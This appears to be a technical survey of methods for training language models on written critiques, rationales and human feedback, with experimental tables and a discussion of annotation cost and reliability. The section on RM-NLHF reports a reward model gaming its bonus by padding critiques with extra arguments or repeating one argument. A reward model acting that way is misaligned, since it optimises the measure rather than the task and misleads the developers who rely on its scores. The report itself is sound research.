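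Predicting critiques is useful when the model almost always fails. If its success rate is 0.1%, about 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct one. Rewards alone give the model nothing to learn from in those groups, but every failed attempt still gets a critique. Song and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a reward-only learner with a success rate of $\varepsilon$ needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate even one component of a useful update. They also show that predicting critiques can improve parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect.

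The learner in the experiments was Llama-3.1-8B, and the table gives the accuracy of its first attempts after training. In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. LitBench scores stories from 1 to 10.

| Task | Untrained | Rewards only | Rewards, with critiques in the conversation | Distilling second attempts | Predicting critiques |
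|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both methods more than doubled accuracy on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, with about one more problem solved on AIME. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback helps most when the test problems closely resemble the training problems, as they do in the puzzles. Putting the critiques in the conversation without also using them in the training objective did little to improve first attempts, except on Binary Matrix.

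To test whether the wording of the critiques mattered, the team replaced each one with a sentence that only told the model whether its previous answer was correct. With this change, distilling second attempts worked considerably worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. A second attempt and knowing whether the first was correct therefore do not fully explain the gains.

But the critic, Qwen3-235B, was much larger than the learner, Llama-3.1-8B. It could often have solved the problems itself, so its critiques may have passed on knowledge the learner lacked. The one-sentence verdicts removed this knowledge along with the explanation, so the test can't separate their effects. Training the learner on Qwen3-235B's own solutions, or using a critic no stronger than the learner, would help separate them, but the main comparison includes neither. The "rewards only" column therefore compares a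 learner that had help from a stronger model with one that had none.

Critiques can also help reinforcement learning when every attempt in a group fails. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, show the model all its failed attempts and their critiques, then ask for new versions. If one succeeds, it replaces a failed attempt in the group. In a group of eight, this raises the average reward from 0 to 0.125, so the success gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. On three tests of open-ended writing and conversation, Llama-3.1-8B trained this way needed fewer than half as many steps to reach the final score of a model trained on rewards from the same judge.

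### Combining prediction with distillation

In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do both at once. The models acted as customer service agents for an online shop, and the feedback was whatever the software returned after each action. The researchers measured the share of tasks that the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Tasks solved |
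|---|---|
| None | 27.2% |
| Self-distillation only | 29.4% |
| Predicting feedback only | 20.1% |
| Both | 38.7% |

Learning to predict feedback seems to make a model better at using it. When given the feedback, as it is when producing targets for self-distillation, the model had a success rate of 46.7% after training on both feedback prediction and self-distillation, and 30.1% after self-distillation alone.

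Training on prediction alone made the agents worse. Luo and colleagues saw the same effect in mathematics, where training Qwen2.5-7B only to write critiques lowered its average score from 27.0% to 9.1%. They attribute the drop to the coarse comments in their data, since the same approach can work with detailed critiques. Prediction helped in the experiments that also trained the model to answer or act.

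Giving the model that supplies the targets more information does not always improve results either. When Guo and colleagues tested an earlier self-distillation method on the same tasks, adding the true outcomes and explicit success or failure messages to its feedback lowered the success rate from 30.4% to 22.5%. Song and Zheng reach a similar conclusion from other studies. A complete solution may be hard to learn from if the model's own attempt has taken a different route.

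### Habits that come with the feedback

In distillation, a student model learns to match the predictions of a teacher model. With written feedback, the teacher is often the student itself with the feedback in its prompt. Developers may instead use a larger model, an average of the student's earlier versions, or a frozen copy from before training. Such a teacher differs from the student in ways unrelated to the feedback, and the student learns those differences too.

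Suppose a teacher starts half of its answers with a bullet point, whether or not it sees the feedback, and the student does so 5% of the time. Ordinary distillation pushes the student towards 50%, even though the feedback didn't mention formatting. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Moeini, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing the teacher's predictions with and without the feedback. The two predictions are equal for the bullet point, so the student should keep using it 5% of the time.

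The size of the change still has to be measured somehow. Let $b$ be a token's probability without the feedback and $f$ its probability with it. An obvious score is the log-ratio, $\log(f/b)$. Moeini and colleagues instead use the relative distance:

$$d = \begin{cases} \dfrac{f-b}{1-b} & \text{if } f \ge b \\[2ex] \dfrac{f-b}{b} & \text{if } f < b \end{cases}$$

This is the change in probability as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. The two scores can rank the same changes differently:

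| Effect of the feedback | Log-ratio | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| First token rises from 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Second token rises from 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The first token has the higher log-ratio because its probability doubled, but the second has the higher relative distance because its probability moved a third of the way to certainty, compared with about 1% for the first.

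Moeini and colleagues reject the log-ratio because it is inconsistent. If the feedback supports the first token more strongly than the second, it should also count more strongly against "any token but the first" than against "any token but the second". The probability of the first alternative falls from 0.99 to 0.98, and that of the second falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The log-ratios are therefore −0.01 and −0.41, which is the wrong order. The relative distances are −0.01 and −0.33, which match the ranking in the table. A theorem from inductive logic shows that a score meets this requirement and three other conditions only if it ranks changes in the same order as the relative distance.

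The score then adjusts the student's own probabilities, so that the target for each token $v$ is

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(v) \propto \pi_{\text{student}}(v)\, e^{\beta d(v)}$$

In the main experiments, $\beta$ was 10, which multiplies the first token's probability by 1.1 and the second's by 28. A token with a score of zero, such as the bullet point, is unchanged at this step. Rescaling then makes all the probabilities add up to one.

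Consistency does not guarantee better training, and the relative distance can give too little weight to a correct token that remains unlikely. If the feedback raises such a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%, its score is only 0.009, so the student learns little from it. But the log-ratio can teach the student to prefer a wrong token. In an artificial task with three tokens, feedback raised the correct token from 95% to 98% and a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%, and the log-ratio rewarded the wrong token more. Once such cases made up about 60% of the data, the student trained with the log-ratio came to prefer the wrong token, while the one trained with the relative distance always preferred the correct token.

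The method also changes which answers the student learns from. In the example about water, the useful correction came at the comma, and the later tokens carried little information. A student that goes wrong early may therefore learn very little from a detailed critique. Moeini and colleagues add answers that the teacher writes after reading the feedback, so the student also trains on text that follows the right choice. In the main experiments, the student and the teacher each wrote half of the training answers.

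The next table compares the full method with two others. Direct matching trains the student to match the predictions the teacher makes when it sees the feedback. The log-ratio method uses the log-ratio to adjust the predictions of a frozen copy of the student. Both train only on the student's answers.

| Test | Untrained | Direct matching | Log-ratio | Moeini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
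| Recall of 20 invented facts | 2.8% | 61.0% | 41.7% | 98.3% |
| Planning for a robot | 57.3% | 73.7% | 60.8% | 82.1% |
| Chemistry | 31.9% | 35.9% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| Physics | 53.8% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 66.9% |
| Biology | 22.1% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 28.2% |
| Materials science | 68.4% | 73.2% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| Use of software tools | 47.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% | 61.9% |

The method had the highest average on every test, by a wide margin on the first four. On the last three, its confidence intervals overlap those of the better competing method, so the differences could be due to chance.

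These results don't show how much of the gain came from filtering out the teacher's habits. The artificial task tested the new score alone, but the comparison on real tasks changed the score and added teacher answers at the same time. The teacher was also a frozen copy of the untrained student, so it had fewer habits foreign to the student to pass on than another developer's model would. The judge that wrote the feedback, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had the correct answers for every test except robot planning, where it had a list of behavioural criteria.

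Filtering the feedback did not prevent side effects either. In shorter runs on software tools, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy from 51.1% to 57.7%, but the same models did worse than the untrained student on the science questions at every value of $\beta$ tested.

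## What do reasons add to comparisons and reward models?

The methods in the last two sections train on critiques or follow-up messages. Other methods still use the evaluator's preference label to determine which answer is better, but add text to help the model learn why. This text can be a rationale for the label or a critique that the reward model generates before scoring or comparing answers.

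### A reason as a direction

The two summaries of the woman's post differed in both length and content, so a reward model could not learn from the label alone which difference had led to Summary A's label. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, addressed this kind of problem by asking people which features mattered to their choice, and which of two items was better on each of those features. They also assumed that features people didn't mention probably didn't matter, so the learner could swap those features between examples to create more training data. The method needs a list of features fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues expected swaps to be hard in text, such as changing only the toxicity of an answer.

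Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, replace the list with an ordinary sentence. Their method, ReCouPLe, is for robots. Suppose that a robot arm should pick up the larger of two cubes, and that the larger cube is red in every training pair. The labels fit "larger" and "red" equally well, and the rationale "the cube is larger" should separate them. The method works as follows:

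1. A language model with fixed parameters turns the description of the task into a vector $\theta$ and the rationale into a vector $\psi$.
2. A trainable encoder turns each recorded attempt $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$ of the same length. The attempt's reward is the inner product $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$.
3. The method splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part along the rationale's direction and a part at right angles to it:

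$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)^\top \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_{\parallel}(\tau)$$

4. The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top\theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top\theta$. Training makes $r_\parallel$ explain the choice and limits the influence of $r_\perp$.

Let $\Delta_\parallel$ and $\Delta_\perp$ be the preferred attempt's lead over the other attempt in each part of the reward. The main loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the first part alone:

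$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_\parallel)$$

The two variants of ReCouPLe treat the other part differently. The equality variant requires both attempts to score the same on it, while the inequality variant only requires its lead to be smaller than the lead along the rationale, and adds the ordinary loss on the total reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eq}} = \Delta_\perp^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ineq}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_\parallel - \Delta_\perp) - \log\sigma(\Delta_\parallel + \Delta_\perp)$$

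If the preferred attempt leads by two points along the rationale and by one point elsewhere, the equality variant penalises the one-point lead elsewhere, whereas the inequality variant largely accepts it. The equality variant therefore suits data in which one reason explains every choice. Both variants also include a term that penalises $r_\parallel$ when it exceeds a set share of the reward's total size, which keeps the rest of the reward from vanishing.

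However, the vector $\psi$ is only a direction, and nothing in these losses links it to the cube's size. If the larger cube were red in all the training data, an encoder that placed redness along $\psi$ would satisfy all the losses. The experiments avoid this problem by combining tasks with opposite colours. The same sentence then has to explain the choice of a red cube in one task and a blue cube in another, and size is the simplest feature that explains both. Developers whose data always pair the same two features would not have this contrast to separate them.

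### Tests with misleading colours and a new task

Hwang and colleagues simulated four tasks in which a robot had to pick up, pull, place or push the larger cube. During training, the larger cube was red for picking up and pulling and blue for placing and pushing. They then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model scored the correct attempt higher. The table gives averages over the tasks. The third row shows an adaptation of the method by Peng and colleagues, which also trains the encoder's score along $\psi$ to predict the label but doesn't restrict the rest of the reward.

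| Reward model | Numerical input, two tasks | Numerical input, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, one model per task | 68.5% | 80.6% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Labels only, one model for all tasks | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Rationale as an extra score | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

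Accuracy below 50% means a reward model usually followed the colour. The equality variant largely corrected this with images, but with numerical input and four tasks it was barely better than a model trained on labels alone, probably because the variety of tasks had already made colour a poor predictor.

Rationales can help even when only some pairs have them. On the picking task with numerical input, the equality variant was right 78.3% of the time when a quarter of the pairs had a rationale and 82.0% when all of them did. A model trained on that task's labels alone was right 54.0% of the time. Using 16 different wordings of the rationale raised the equality variant's accuracy from 82.0% to 86.7%.

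A second experiment tested whether rationales carry over to a new task. The robot learned from three tasks with a small puck: pushing it, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it past a wall. The new task was to lift and place the puck with no wall in the way.

| Reward model | Push | Push past wall | Lift past wall | Lift and place (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 87.3% | 89.3% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
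| Rationale as an extra score | 87.0% | 90.0% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 86.3% | 84.3% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% |

On the new task, the models without ReCouPLe did little better than chance. The improvement is real but modest, and it was measured on only 100 test pairs, so a single run has a standard error of about five percentage points.

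No person wrote these rationales. For the cubes, every pair came with the same sentence. For the puck, a program calculated how much each component of the true reward favoured the better attempt. It then picked one component at random, with larger advantages more likely to be chosen, and looked up a matching sentence. The rationales were therefore nearly always accurate, whereas people's stated reasons may not be. Hwang and colleagues did not test the method on text.

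### Rationales in preference optimization

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added rationales to Direct Preference Optimization for language models. They treat the label and the rationale $r$ as one joint observation, whose probability is that of the label times that of the rationale given the label. This adds one term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, y_c \succ y_r)$$

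The policy learns to favour the chosen answer $y_c$ over the rejected answer $y_r$ and to explain why $y_c$ is better, with $\gamma$ setting the weight of the explanation. As in the methods that predict critiques, the model learns to predict the explanation but can answer new prompts without it.

The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which also wrote the rationales. GPT-4o compared the results. On the Orca dataset, ordinary training levelled off at a win rate of about 60% against the starting model after about 9,000 pairs. Training with rationales reached that level with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%.

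Training with rationales also produced shorter answers. Ordinary training produced answers more than five times as long, even though the chosen answers in Orca were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Many of the rationales praised conciseness, so the model probably learned it from them.

But a model given only the two answers and the label has to guess why the evaluator preferred one, so any information its rationale adds comes from the model's own criteria for a good answer, not from the evaluator. In this case, those criteria seem to have been a better guide than the pattern learned in ordinary training.

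General rationales, which mentioned qualities such as clarity or directness, led to faster learning than detailed rationales that cited specifics of the prompt and the answers. Just and colleagues suggest that general reasons transfer more easily because they recur across examples.

When Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that each one described a different pair, the resulting model won fewer than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the originals. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%. The first result suggests that the shuffled text taught the model to write irrelevant answers, which is worse than teaching it nothing. Neither model was compared with one trained in the ordinary way.

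They also argue theoretically that rationales reduce the amount of data needed, but the argument's assumptions fit real rationales poorly. One assumption is that the label almost determines the rationale. Since a label has only two values, rationales could then vary little, whereas useful ones differ from pair to pair. The argument also concerns a model that is given the rationale while predicting the label, which is not how the new loss works.

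### Correct verdicts with unsound critiques

Written critiques can also improve reward models. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) gave reward models critiques written by another language model as additional input. They found that good critiques made the reward models more accurate and reduced the number of labels needed. A generative reward model instead writes its own critique of the two answers and then names the better one.

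Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes a critique before giving its verdict, and they reward it whenever the verdict matches the preference label. Rewarding only the final result works well for mathematics problems, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right number. But a preference verdict has only two possible values, so a model that guesses would be right half the time. Whenever it guesses correctly, training reinforces the whole critique along with the verdict.

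*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model correctly prefers the first, but its output describes both as factually correct and includes praise for the first one's structure. The human evaluator preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

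The team measured how common this is by comparing critiques by several models with the human critiques in HelpSteer3. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a critique counted as flawed if its main arguments differed too much from the annotator's, even if those arguments were sound.

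### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

The remedy, called RM-NLHF, pays the reward model a bonus for giving the same reasons as a person. A separate language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the core arguments from the generated critique and the human one, leaving out minor complaints, and measures their overlap. Precision is the share of the generated arguments that match a human argument, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the generated critique covers. The F1 score combines them:

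$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose that the annotator made two core arguments. A critique that makes three, one of which matches, has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 score of 0.4. If two of the three match, the score is 0.8. The reward for a critique and its verdict is then

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5 \\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

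where $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus, at most 1. Comparing critiques worked better than asking a language model whether a critique was correct. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, GPT-5 mini gave the right answer 49% of the time when asked directly and 86% of the time when it compared core arguments.

The reward model learned to exploit these measures. When the bonus depended on recall alone, the model wrote as many arguments as possible to cover whatever the annotator might have said. When the bonus used the F1 score, the model eventually began repeating the same argument, and Wang and colleagues had to prompt GPT-5 mini to check for repetition.

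Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. The team used these pairs to train a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward $R$ from the prompt, the two answers and the generated critique. MetaRM then estimated the bonus for the remaining pairs. The reward model's critiques change during training, so each step first updates MetaRM on new critiques of the human-annotated pairs. Without these updates, MetaRM became less accurate over time. Using the bonus only for pairs with human critiques worked worse than using no bonus at all, which the team attributed to inconsistent rewards.

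The bonus improved the 7-billion-parameter reward model on all seven benchmarks, but the average gain was small. The average was 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for the same training without the bonus. The published overall score of 64.8% leaves out one benchmark.

The effects on other models looked larger. The team used each of the two reward models to train a policy, and four language models compared the policies' answers. The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons on average and lost 39.4%. RM-NLHF's critiques were also more useful for editing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using them, 87.2% of the programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% when it used critiques from the model trained on verdicts alone.

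### Keeping the points of a critique separate

RM-NLHF reduces an annotator's critique to a yes-or-no bonus. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to preserve more of it. They use a language model to turn each human critique into a rubric, a list of points that a good critique of those two answers should make. One model learns to write such rubrics for new pairs, and another checks whether a generated critique gets each point right, omits it or gets it wrong. With $m$ points right, $u$ missing and $e$ wrong, the critique's score is

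$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A false statement counts against a critique twice as much as an omission. For example, a critique with two points right, one missing and one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. As in RM-NLHF, the score adds a bonus only if the verdict is right.

EnGRICH also uses the list when all of the reward model's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict. It then prompts the model for a new attempt that can replace a failed one, much as Huang and colleagues do with failed answers. The prompt includes one of the model's critiques, the rubric and the result for each point, but leaves out the correct verdict.

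Li and colleagues compared the methods on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two base models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Supervised finetuning on human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

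RM-NLHF showed no clear advantage over training on verdicts alone. The policies trained with these reward models also scored about the same on three tests. The developers of a competing method ran this comparison, using different base models and much less data, so it doesn't refute the original result. However, the original gain was small.

EnGRICH gained about three points over training on verdicts alone, but human critiques explain only part of the gain. The rubric writer keeps learning while the reward model trains. It learns partly from preference labels, getting a higher reward when its rubrics score critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. When Li and colleagues stopped this learning on Gemma3-12B, average accuracy fell to 66.7%, slightly below training on verdicts alone. Restricting the rubrics to the pairs with human critiques gave 67.4%, the same as verdicts alone.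 The rubric writer therefore seems to need to adapt what it learns from human critiques to other data before that learning improves verdicts. Human critiques still mattered, since accuracy and critique quality both rose as the number of these critiques increased from zero to 12,000.

### From critiques to rewards for particular words

A critique often concerns one part of an answer, but the methods above still give the reward model a single reward for each critique and verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, instead convert a critique of a policy's answer into rewards for the phrases it concerns:

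1. GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a critique, and quotes the phrases that the critique supports as good or poor.
2. A reward model with 8 billion parameters learns to produce the same kind of critique and quotations.
3. During reinforcement learning, the reward model reads each new answer by the policy. Every token in a good phrase receives +1, every token in a poor phrase −1, and every other token 0.
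4. The reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses these numbers in place of one score for the whole answer.

In a programming example, the task was to check whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order. A conventional reward model gave the faulty program a score of −2, which did not show where the fault was. Text2Grad's reward model generated feedback quoting the loop that caused the error and explaining that the program never joined the strings.

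The numerical rewards show where the fault is and whether the phrase was good or bad, but they omit the explanation and the fix it contained, so the policy has to find a working replacement by trial and error. A fatal bug also gets the same −1 as an awkward word. PPO makes the location less precise by passing part of each reward back to earlier tokens, because choosing those tokens may have led to the later ones. With a typical discount of 0.95 per token, a token 20 places before a poor phrase still receives about 36% of the penalty.

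Omissions are harder to convert because there are no words to quote. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o generates a critique that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, then marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor, although the critique mentions neither phrase. The instructions allow this because a phrase can count as poor if something more important could replace it. For the critique "B leaves out why she quit", the method would similarly have to penalise something that Summary B contains, such as "nothing lined up".

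This matters for the experiment on summaries, which used the dataset that Scheurer and colleagues had collected for ILF, because most of the human critiques in it concerned missing information. Text2Grad nevertheless did best on all three kinds of task:

| Training | Summaries (overlap with human-written ones, ROUGE-L) | Programs that pass | Questions (AlpacaEval win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.224 | 61.0% | 32.6% |
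| PPO with one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3% | 30.1% |
| Text2Grad without written explanations | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

In the fourth row, GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining its judgment. On programs and questions, this version did worse than PPO with a single score. Rewarding particular words evidently doesn't help by itself, and the written explanation seems to have helped GPT-4o choose better phrases. When the team labelled about 70% of the tokens in each summary instead of about 30%, ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, because many of the extra labels went to words that had little to do with quality.

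The reward model also had trouble identifying poor phrases. Of the tokens it marked as poor, GPT-4o had marked 84% in programs, 58% in summaries and 46% in answers to general questions. In those answers, the reward model also missed 78% of the tokens that GPT-4o marked as poor. Programming errors are usually in a particular line, but the faults of an essay or a piece of advice may not be in any single phrase.

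## How hard and how costly is it to get good written feedback?

A person needs a few minutes to write a good critique. A language model can generate one at almost no cost, and users complain to chatbots without being asked. Cheaper feedback usually takes more work to sift for the usable parts.

### Paying people to write critiques

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on a 5,000-item dataset and all their human evaluations, so each training item cost at most $8. They hired annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI and kept 31 who did well in a trial. For each Reddit post, one annotator chose the better of two summaries, wrote a critique of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The critique could take any form but had to address the summary's most important shortcoming.

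The team also timed the annotators on a smaller set of posts, leaving out times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes.

| Task | Average time | Working time for 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two summaries | 61.5 seconds | 85 hours |
| Write a critique | 182.5 seconds | 253 hours |
| Write an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds | 272 hours |

If pay is proportional to time, a critique cost at most about $3.30 and a comparison at most about $1.10, so a developer could buy about three comparisons for the price of one critique. Critiques cost almost as much as demonstrations, which a model can imitate directly.

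The critiques averaged 20 tokens, or about 15 words, which most people can type in well under a minute. Annotators probably spent most of the three minutes reading another summary and working out what was wrong with it. An annotator who has just compared two summaries should need less time to write a rationale, because they have already read both.

Reliability is harder to measure for critiques than for labels. On ten posts, the annotators' comparisons agreed with the researchers' 81% of the time and with each other's 70% of the time. Critiques have no equivalent figure, since two people can name different faults and both be right. The annotators reported that 92% of their critiques mentioned every important shortcoming, but this is their own assessment.

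### Why 100 critiques were enough in 2022 but not in 2023

In a 2022 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, 100 critiques written by the researchers led to good summaries, but in 2023, 100 critiques written by hired annotators brought no benefit. One difference is that the researchers had to say how to improve the summary, whereas the hired annotators could just describe a fault.

Much else changed between the two experiments, however. The win rates in the last three rows are against human-written summaries.

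| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the critiques | The researchers | Hired annotators |
| Selection of refinements | Best of 20, by similarity to the critique | Best of 5, by a language model |
| Human-written summaries used for comparison | Reddit users' own | Annotators' |
| Judges of the final summaries | The researchers | Hired evaluators |
| Test posts | 100 | 698 |
| GPT-3 finetuned on 100 refinements | 51.0% | 19.6% |
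| GPT-3 finetuned on 100 first summaries | 44.0% | 19.6% |
| Instruction-following model, no further training | 35.0% | 22.5% |

The drop from 51.0% to 19.6% is partly because the 2023 test compared every method against the annotators' summaries instead of the Reddit users' own. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries 72% of the time.

The harder test does not explain why the order of the methods changed, and the critiques cannot fully explain it. Finetuning on the first summaries involves no critiques, yet it also went from beating the instruction-following model to losing to it. Something else must have contributed, such as the prompts or the finetuning settings, which also differed.

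The critiques could explain why the gap between refinements and first summaries disappeared. In a direct comparison in 2022, evaluators preferred the model trained on refinements 57% of the time, with a standard error of five percentage points, so the original advantage may have been partly luck.

There is better evidence that the two sets of critiques differed in kind. In 2022, the team selected refinements by embedding each refinement and its critique and measuring their similarity, which works if the critique describes the desired text. With the annotators' critiques, this method did no better than random selection (48.3%). Adding a critique also improved refinements less in 2023.

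Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the more varied feedback was a significant cause of the weaker result, but they list seven differences between the experiments and did not test them separately. A developer could test the effect of varied feedback cheaply by giving two groups of annotators the same summaries and asking only one group to prescribe a fix.

### Keeping thousands of annotators careful

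With 31 annotators, researchers can read much of the feedback themselves, but larger projects need formal checks. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA employed about 1,000 annotators through the company Scale AI. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and the company removed the work of annotators whom it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others.

The next version, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was much larger, with more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, and a degree or experience as software engineers to judge code. Three to five people evaluated each pair of answers. The guidelines required each person to write 50 to 250 words about each answer and another 10 to 50 words about their preference, so a pair with three annotators comes with at least 330 words of feedback.

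Much of this work never reached the training data. As with the preference scores, the team kept only the three critiques whose ratings agreed most, so when five people evaluated an answer, it discarded two of their critiques. If those three ratings still differed widely, the team dropped the whole item, reasoning that somebody had probably overlooked or misunderstood something important.

Wang and colleagues filtered out outlier ratings, which early samples had suggested were usually mistaken. But when only one annotator notices a serious bug, that annotator's low rating is the outlier, and the filter removes the most useful critique. Filtering also raises measured agreement. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the preference scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but they calculated it after removing outliers and attribute it partly to that step.

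How annotators score answers can also depend on who trains them. Scale AI's annotators usually called one answer "better", while annotators at Translated, another company, more often gave scores near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgments, although the prompts given to Translated's annotators may also have been easier.

Annotators' incentives also matter. After the critiques were written, a separate group of annotators edited the answers to follow them. At first, many editors ignored the critiques and made the changes they preferred. The researchers examined these disagreements and found that the critics were right much more often. Wang and colleagues point out that a critic loses nothing by raising a serious criticism, but an editor who accepts it has to do a major rewrite. The bad edits shortened answers by an average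 of 122 characters, which fits this explanation, since deleting text is easier than writing it. Some of these items had to be edited again.

Developers can also use written feedback to catch careless workers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset called Community Alignment, for which annotators worked in groups of 500 from one country and language. A group could move on from training only if reviewers rated at least 85% of its written feedback as medium or high quality. Reviewers also looked for copied text and signs that an AI tool had written the feedback. The project removed more than 350 people for failing repeated checks.

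### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Even a careful annotator may not know why they preferred an answer. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they described differences in quality that did not exist.

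Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice (*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*). Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

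In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with people comparing chatbot answers. Fifty crowdworkers each judged 20 pairs. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked the worker to explain why it was better. Four times per worker, the page showed the rejected answer instead.

One participant compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the association with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

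Language models sorted the reasons for all 200 swaps, with manual checks:

| Content of the written reason | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Points out the swap | 9.0% |
| Fits the answer the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Fits the answer on the page | 21.0% |
| Too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

People failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This threatens preference labels less than Wu suggests, because annotation software does not normally swap people's answers, and the original click still records what they chose. The results are more worrying for rationales, since in about a fifth of cases people explained a preference they had not expressed. When people missed a swap, their reasons were no different in length or writing time from ordinary ones, so those measures would not help a developer find the false ones.

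In the same table, 62% of the reasons that clearly fitted one answer fitted the person's real choice, even though the page showed the other one. Many participants evidently remembered something about why they had chosen. The design also made mistakes easy because the page showed only one answer, whereas professional annotators can often see both while they write. Vague reasons may be the larger practical problem, since they made up over a third of the sample and would have taught a model almost nothing.

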